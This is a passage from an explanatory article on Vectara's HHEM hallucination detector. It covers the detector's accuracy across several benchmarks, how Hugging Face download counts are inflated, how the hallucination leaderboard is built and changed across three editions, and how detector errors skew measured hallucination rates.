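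Tamber and colleagues then proposed *FaithJudge*. Before an LLM judges a summary, FaithJudge gives it other summaries of the same article in which people have marked and labelled the hallucinations. With nine such examples, o3-mini reached 84.0% on FaithBench, compared with 68.8% with the best of the ordinary prompts. It caught 322 of 396 clearly hallucinated summaries and wrongly flagged 27 of 203 consistent ones.

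The method needs human annotations for each source article, so it suits a fixed benchmark but cannot check answers about unannotated documents. A company that wants to check live answers still has to choose among detectors that need only the source and the answer, such as HHEM.

### Why one score can hide a false sentence

HHEM scores the whole text at once, so a long supported passage may outweigh a short unsupported one, as in the *Boyhood* example. Strictly, a summary should count as hallucinated if it contains even one unsupported detail, but HHEM's design doesn't enforce that rule, so the model has to learn it from examples.

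The results of a December 2025 experiment by Zhang, Wang and Meng, reported in *Hallucination Detection and Evaluation of Large Language Model*, fit this explanation. They used an HHEM model whose file size matches that of HHEM-2.1-Open. On short answers to questions, the model caught 67.2% of hallucinations and passed 86.6% of consistent answers. On summaries, it caught 32.2% of hallucinations and passed 79.4% of consistent summaries. The researchers attributed the difference to long summaries in which only a few sentences were wrong.

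They then split each summary into segments, retrieved the relevant parts of the source for each segment, and scored each one separately. If any segment scored low, they halved the score of the whole summary. Scores cannot exceed 1, so halving always gives 0.5 or less, and one low-scoring segment is enough to flag the summary. Recall rose to 54.4%, but the share of consistent summaries wrongly flagged also rose, from 20.6% to 31.0%.

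Checking a summary in segments tends to produce more false alarms, because each segment is another chance for a mistake. If a detector wrongly flags 3% of supported claims and its errors are independent, a fully consistent summary with ten claims has a 26% chance of at least one false alarm. Splitting can also remove context, for instance when a sentence starts with "he" and the name is in the previous sentence.

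Tamber and colleagues found that splitting does not always help. They had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model break summaries into claims and scored each claim with HHEM-2.1-Open. Balanced accuracy rose from 52.6% to 66.7% on FaithBench and from 64.4% to 67.7% on RAGTruth's summaries, but fell from 76.6% to 73.2% on AggreFact-SOTA and from 69.4% to 60.9% on MeetingBank. Using a large LLM to prepare the claims also gives up much of HHEM's advantage in speed and cost. Splitting by sentence costs less, but users should test it on their own texts first.

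### Outside tests and newer LLM judges

*Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG* (Sardana, 2025) compared HHEM 2.1 with four other methods on six question-answering datasets, including ones on financial reports and medical research. Cleanlab sells one of those four methods, the Trustworthy Language Model (TLM), and hosts the study's code. TLM was among the top two on every dataset, and HHEM was never among the leaders. On DROP, whose questions require counting and arithmetic, only TLM and a plain LLM judge appeared very useful. Both ran on GPT-4o mini, a small, cheap model.

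Sardana tested whether detectors could find *incorrect* answers, whereas HHEM checks whether the source supports an answer. An answer that repeats an error in the source is incorrect but consistent with the source, so HHEM should pass it. However, many incorrect answers in these datasets are also unsupported, so this difference probably explains only part of HHEM's poor performance. HHEM did better when the premise included the user's question as well as the retrieved text.

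A test closer to HHEM's purpose came in March 2026. In *RT4CHART*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sent answers to Vectara's commercial service and used the recommended threshold of 0.5. They do not name the HHEM version. It was probably HHEM-2.3, the newest at the time, although they also cite the page for HHEM-2.1-Open.

They used two corrected versions of RAGTruth because the original annotators had missed many hallucinations. A second round of annotation raised the number of marked passages in RAGTruth++'s 408 responses from 86 to 865. Some of the missed errors were small. For example, one source reported that 100 people were ill, 95 passengers and 5 crew, but the LLM wrote "100 passengers and 5 crew". The missing labels distort every result on the original RAGTruth, including Vectara's, because a detector that correctly flags an unmarked error is scored as raising a false alarm.

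| Detector | RAGTruth++ precision | RAGTruth++ recall | RAGTruth-Enhance precision | RAGTruth-Enhance recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vectara's HHEM service | 100% | 26.9% | 89.4% | 60.8% |
| RT4CHART with GPT-4o mini | 84.5% | 71.8% | 78.1% | 92.0% |
| RT4CHART with GLM-4.7 | 80.8% | 98.3% | 66.3% | 99.2% |

RT4CHART, the researchers' own method, splits an answer into claims and has an LLM check each one, first against blocks of the source and then against the whole source. With GPT-4o mini, this cost about one cent per answer. A single GPT-4o mini prompt, without the separate checks, still caught more than twice as many hallucinated answers as HHEM on RAGTruth++, with 86.1% precision and 63.0% recall.

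HHEM produced no false alarms on RAGTruth++, which suggests that the 0.5 cutoff was too low for this data. A higher cutoff might have caught many more hallucinations with few false alarms, but Yu and colleagues did not report results for other cutoffs. They also created RAGTruth-Enhance themselves, using an LLM to choose which of the original labels to review. This may favour LLM-based methods.

The service's recall was more than twice as high on RAGTruth-Enhance as on RAGTruth++, although both come from the same corpus. RAGTruth-Enhance is larger and includes a third task, writing descriptions from structured data, and different people corrected its labels. The gap supports a point in *Mycelium* (2026), a study of hallucination benchmarks, that a score depends on both the detector and the benchmark, so no single recall figure for HHEM will hold for all uses.

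HHEM does much worse on some specialised texts. In *HalluPeer* (2026), Lin, Yao and colleagues inserted false claims into human-written reviews of machine-learning papers and tested HHEM-2.1-Open alongside other detectors and prompted LLMs, including GPT-5.2. On whole reviews, HHEM and the three other specialised detectors scored no more than 0.03 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. HHEM did slightly better on single sentences, but the best prompted LLM method reached 0.61. Reviews are unusually hard for HHEM because they mix facts with opinions, and a paper rarely supports a reviewer's complaint that its experiments are unconvincing. The detectors also received only passages retrieved from the paper by keyword search, which may have lacked the necessary evidence.

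These tests don't show how HHEM-2.3 compares with the strongest current judges. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (October 2026) tested six models, including two from the GPT-6 family, but not HHEM.

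## Downloads, the leaderboard and other uses

HHEM's best-known use is Vectara's hallucination leaderboard, a public ranking of LLMs by how often their summaries contain unsupported material. The open models have millions of recorded downloads, but nobody knows how many people made them.

### Downloads

Vectara reported more than 100,000 downloads in a press release of 26 March 2024, less than five months after the launch. The total had passed 2 million by October, including 1 million in September, according to Vectara's *Celebrating 2 Million Downloads of HHEM*. Tamber and colleagues reported over 3.5 million downloads in May 2025, the latest total available.

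Vectara took the jump in September as a "very clear indication" that companies were moving RAG into serious production use. This is less convincing given that there were about 1.5 million downloads in the seven months to May 2025, an average of just over 200,000 a month, or a fifth of the September number.

The download totals come from Hugging Face, which counts every request for certain files as a download, according to its *Models Download Stats*. By default, the main file is config.json, a small settings file. The count includes HEAD requests, which ask for information about a file without fetching it. Software that already has a copy of a model often sends a HEAD request to check for a newer version, so the same computer can add to the total each time it loads HHEM. A team whose automated tests load the model 50 times a day could add 1,500 downloads a month.

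Hugging Face's own services have inflated download counts too. In an old forum thread, *How are downloads calculated for a model in the hub?*, a user named jodiak reported about 11 downloads of a private model they had never used. According to the reply, Hugging Face's hosted service for trying out models raised a model's count when it loaded the model.

Hugging Face's download count misses some uses of HHEM. A company can download the model once and check millions of answers with it. The count also excludes downloads from Kaggle, where Vectara shares the weights too, and Hugging Face does not track downloads of the converted version from Familiar Tools. The total leaves out the commercial models. It combines HHEM-1.0-Open with HHEM-2.1-Open because Vectara published both on the same page.

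### How the leaderboard works

Vectara calculates an LLM's hallucination rate in three steps:

1. It gives the LLM each article in a fixed collection, with an instruction to summarize it using only the information in the article.
2. HHEM scores each summary against its article.
3. The hallucination rate is the percentage of summaries that score below 0.5.

LLMs sometimes refuse to summarize an article, so the leaderboard also lists an *answer rate*. Suppose an LLM receives 1,000 articles, refuses 50, and summarizes the other 950, and 38 of those summaries score below 0.5. Its answer rate is 95% and its hallucination rate is 38 out of 950, or 4%. An LLM could lower its hallucination rate by refusing the difficult articles, but this would also lower its answer rate. When Vectara charted the 25 best LLMs in late 2025, it left out any with an answer rate below 95%.

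The ranking does not measure whether a summary is good. An LLM that copied the first sentence of every article would have a hallucination rate close to zero, though the leaderboard also lists average summary length, which would reveal such an extreme case.

### Three editions

The leaderboard has changed its scorer twice and its articles once.

| Edition | Articles | Scorer | Some hallucination rates |
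|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | About 1,000, mostly news | HHEM-1.0-Open | GPT-4 3.0%, PaLM-Chat 27.2% |
| August 2024 | About 1,000, mostly news | HHEM-2.1 (sources disagree) | In August 2025: Finix-S1-32B 0.6%, GPT-4 1.8%, Falcon-7B 29.9% |
| Late 2025 | Over 7,700, undisclosed | HHEM-2.3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 3.3%, Gemini 3 Pro 13.6% |

The articles in the first two editions came mainly from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. Tamber and colleagues report that the median article is 217 words long and that a quarter are longer than about 424 words. If the first edition used the same articles, more than a quarter of them exceeded HHEM-1.0-Open's 512-token limit.

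Sources disagree about which model scored the second edition of the leaderboard. Tamber and colleagues, several of whom worked at Vectara, wrote that it was HHEM-2.1-Open. But Ecosyste.ms' *hallucination-leaderboard*, a copy of Vectara's description from August 2025, names HHEM-2.1 and calls it the company's commercial model. Vectara's *Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM) leaderboard* on Hugging Face also names HHEM-2.1 and warns that the open model "may produce slightly different results". The commercial model is more likely, since both descriptions distinguish it from the open one.

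Changing the scorer made a large difference. Four LLMs have exactly the same answer rate and average summary length in Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* (2023) as in the August 2025 copy, which suggests that Vectara kept these LLMs' old summaries and rescored them with the new scorer.

| LLM | Average summary length | Rate in 2023 | Rate in August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 81.1 words | 3.0% | 1.8% |
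| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 84.1 words | 3.5% | 1.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | 84.9 words | 5.1% | 5.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 119.9 words | 5.6% | 11.3% |

GPT-4's rate fell by more than a third while that of Llama 2 7B doubled. The smaller model went from hallucinating about twice as often as GPT-4 to more than six times as often, although its summaries apparently had not changed. Comparing rates from different editions is therefore a poor way to measure progress.

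By August 2025 the leading LLMs were also too close together to rank. Twenty-five had hallucination rates below 2%. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, had a rate of 1.4%, and the much older GPT-4 had 1.8%. Vectara calculated the rates on 831 articles that every LLM had summarized, so a gap of 0.4 points is about three summaries.

Vectara gave this clustering as a reason for replacing the articles. The new ones cover ten subjects, including law, medicine and finance, and are up to 32,000 tokens long. Vectara calls about half of them high-complexity texts, such as a technical manual for a computer chip. There are nine times as many articles as before, so chance variation in a rate is about a third as large. In its launch post, Vectara says only that the commercial HHEM scores the summaries, but DEV.co's *hallucination-leaderboard*, a May 2026 profile of the project, names the version as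 HHEM-2.3.

Hallucination rates rose sharply in the new edition, and the order changed. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 all exceeded 10%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, came first with 3.3%, although in August more than 40 LLMs had lower rates than it did. Several of the LLMs with high rates are reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Their summaries may include more conclusions that the article does not state, though Vectara has not tested this. Reasoning cannot be the whole explanation, because o3-mini, also a reasoning model, had one of the lowest rates in the previous edition, at 0.8%.

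Vectara attributed the higher rates to the harder articles. It had also changed the scorer and the prompt, which now forbids inference and limits a summary to 20% of the article's length. Vectara could separate these effects by scoring the old summaries with HHEM-2.3.

Vectara also found higher hallucination rates on longer articles. LLMs probably make more mistakes on long texts, but HHEM may too. Vectara's published accuracy tests of HHEM-2.3 used sources far shorter than 32,000 tokens, so they cannot show how much of the increase comes from HHEM's own errors.

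### How detector errors distort a rate

The leaderboard reports the share of summaries that HHEM flags, which differs from the share that contain hallucinations. HHEM misses some hallucinated summaries and wrongly flags some consistent ones:

measured rate = recall × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

HHEM-2.1-Open flagged 31.9% of the inconsistent summaries in RAGTruth and wrongly flagged about 3.0% of the consistent ones. The table applies those rates to two imaginary LLMs.

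| True rate | Hallucinated and flagged | Consistent but flagged | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 5.9% |
| 2% | 0.6% | 3.0% | 3.6% |

The first LLM hallucinates five times as often as the second, but its measured rate is only 1.6 times as high. The errors lower the first LLM's measured rate and raise the second's. Most of the summaries flagged for the second LLM are false alarms.

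Anyone who knows both error rates can reverse the calculation:

true rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

For the first LLM, this is (5.9 − 3.0) / (31.9 − 3.0), which gives back 10%.

The example is an illustration, not an estimate for the current leaderboard, which uses a different HHEM model and different articles. Its figures do not fit the previous edition either. If HHEM's false-alarm rate were 3.0%, an LLM that never hallucinated would still have a measured hallucination rate of 3.0%, yet more than 40 LLMs had lower rates in August 2025. HHEM must have raised far fewer false alarms on those LLMs' summaries than on RAGTruth's. Readers cannot tell from the low measured rates how many hallucinations HHEM missed.

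In this example the LLMs keep their order because the detector is equally accurate on both, which may not be true in practice. Suppose one LLM hallucinates in 10% of its summaries, but so subtly that HHEM catches only 30% of the cases. Another hallucinates in 5%, but more obviously, and HHEM catches 80%. With a false-alarm rate of 1% for both, their measured hallucination rates are 3.9% and 5.0%, so the LLM that hallucinates twice as often ranks higher. Vectara could check for this by having people label a sample of summaries from each LLM.

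### Private articles and a commercial scorer

For the leaderboard's earlier editions, Vectara published the summaries with their source articles, so anyone could read the summaries HHEM had flagged or rescore the whole set with HHEM-2.1-Open. FaithBench took its 75 difficult passages from this collection. But LLM developers could also have trained their models on the articles, many of which were public before the leaderboard existed.

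Keeping the new articles private makes such training much harder. It also prevents outsiders from checking whether a flagged summary contains a hallucination, or whether some subjects produce more false alarms than others, so they have to rely on Vectara's percentages.

Using a commercial scorer involves a similar trade-off. The leaderboard gains a more accurate detector, but outsiders cannot examine it or keep a copy.

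This matters more because Vectara has a stake in the results. It sells HHEM and makes an LLM called Mockingbird. In August 2025, a version of Mockingbird was fifth on Vectara's leaderboard, with a hallucination rate of 0.9%. There is no evidence that Vectara favoured its own model. Still, a developer that builds both an LLM and its judge can easily tune one to suit the other, even by accident, for example by using HHEM scores to choose the LLM's training data.

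Other leaderboards use different judges. Google's FACTS Grounding combined the verdicts of three LLMs from competing companies, and the Hallucination Index from the software company Galileo used GPT-4o alone. Tamber and colleagues started a second Vectara leaderboard scored by FaithJudge. An LLM that scores well with several of these judges is a safer choice than one that ranks first on only one leaderboard.

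### Uses in other projects and products

Intel used the leaderboard to promote its Neural Chat 7B model. *Do Smaller Models Hallucinate More?*, which Intel republished from Vectara's blog in 2024, cited the model's low hallucination rate as evidence that a small LLM can keep to its source. A testimonial on Intel's site credited the result to the "open source" HHEM, which at the time meant HHEM-1.0-Open. The model still did well after the leaderboard changed scorers. In August 2025, Neural Chat 7B v3-3, a successor or possibly the same version, had a rate of 2.6%, compared with 3.9% for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has almost 60 times as many parameters.

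Evaluation toolkits use HHEM as a component. RAGAS can use HHEM-2.1-Open instead of an LLM to check the claims in an answer. An LLM still has to extract the claims, so this saves only part of the cost. Open RAG Eval, Vectara's free toolkit for testing RAG systems, uses the open HHEM model for its hallucination metric. It also has other metrics, such as whether the search found relevant passages.

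HalluLens, a 2025 benchmark from researchers at Meta and elsewhere, includes the HHEM leaderboard among its tests of whether LLMs contradict or go beyond a source. That test has the same strengths and detector errors as the leaderboard.

The Factual Consistency Score on Vectara's platform does not identify which sentence is wrong. Vectara sells a separate tool for that, the Hallucination Corrector, which Vectara's *How we fine-tuned Mockingbird V3 MM for semiconductor AI agents* describes as finding inaccuracies and suggesting fixes. A customer could screen every answer with HHEM and send only the low-scoring ones to the corrector, but hallucinations that HHEM misses would then never reach it.

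The OECD lists HHEM in its catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, as a way to measure robustness and make a system's reliability more transparent. The entry describes the DeBERTa design of HHEM-1.0-Open but cites a 2024 revision of the Hugging Face page, so someone using the catalogue could download a different model from the one described.
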